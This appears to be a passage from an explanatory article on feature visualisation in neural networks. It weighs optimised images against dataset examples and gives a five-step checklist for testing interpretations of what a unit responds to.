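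The human experiments partly answer the objection. Participants who saw optimised images predicted the activations of new photographs much better than chance. Adjusting an image to look meaningful doesn't by itself help people do this, so at least some of the images' content reflected the network. The small difference between hand-picked and random channels suggests that published GoogLeNet examples are not wildly unrepresentative. Neither result rules out the same problem in a new image made with new settings.

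### The case for using optimised images

Defenders argue that optimisation gives researchers control over causes, as in the example of the bird and the branch. The covering experiment found no measurable benefit from this control, since photographs did as well as the optimised images. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because the experiment tested only whether people could use the images to predict the effect of one coarse kind of edit.

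Optimised images can also suggest explanations that are hard to see in photographs. The diagonal strokes for feature 9984 of the diffusion model are an example. In exploratory work like this, an image only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing.

The other common reply is that nobody should use the images alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation by itself would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using it to explore, alongside dataset examples and other methods, and not to confirm a hypothesis. The advice is sensible, but combining optimised images with dataset examples does not replace a test. In the covering experiment, people who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than people who saw only one kind.

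Dataset examples have biases of their own. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a researcher collects every photograph above some activation threshold, many may be only just above it. A slightly different threshold could then produce a noticeably different collection and a different interpretation.

### A checklist

These five checks turn an optimised image into a claim that others can test:

1. Run the optimisation from several seeds, for example five, with the same settings. Show every result, or choose which ones to show by a rule fixed in advance. If only one run contains the supposed feature, the image is a weak basis for a claim about the target.

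2. Compare the images with dataset examples. Include photographs with high, moderate and low activations, because low ones made prediction much easier in the experiments. Record whether the optimised image exceeds the best photograph, and by how much.

3. Write down what the target responds to, then predict which photograph in each of 20 new pairs activates it more. The person predicting shouldn't see the activations first. Someone who guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Use some pairs with less extreme activations, since success at the extremes may not carry over.

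4. Edit photographs to remove the supposed feature and measure the activation again. As a control, make an edit of the same size elsewhere. If covering the fur lowers the activation from 10 to 3 and covering the background lowers it only to 9.5, the fur probably matters. If the edit changes the network's internal representation instead of the pixels, confirm that it had the intended effect. In the work of Gu and colleagues, edits to sparse features of image patches moved the feature in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

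5. Report the settings in enough detail for someone else to repeat the run: the network, the layer, the exact target and objective, the starting image, the regularisers, the random transformations, the optimiser and the number of steps. Also state how many other settings you tried and how you chose the final ones. A good safeguard is to tune the settings on one group of units and then apply them unchanged to another.
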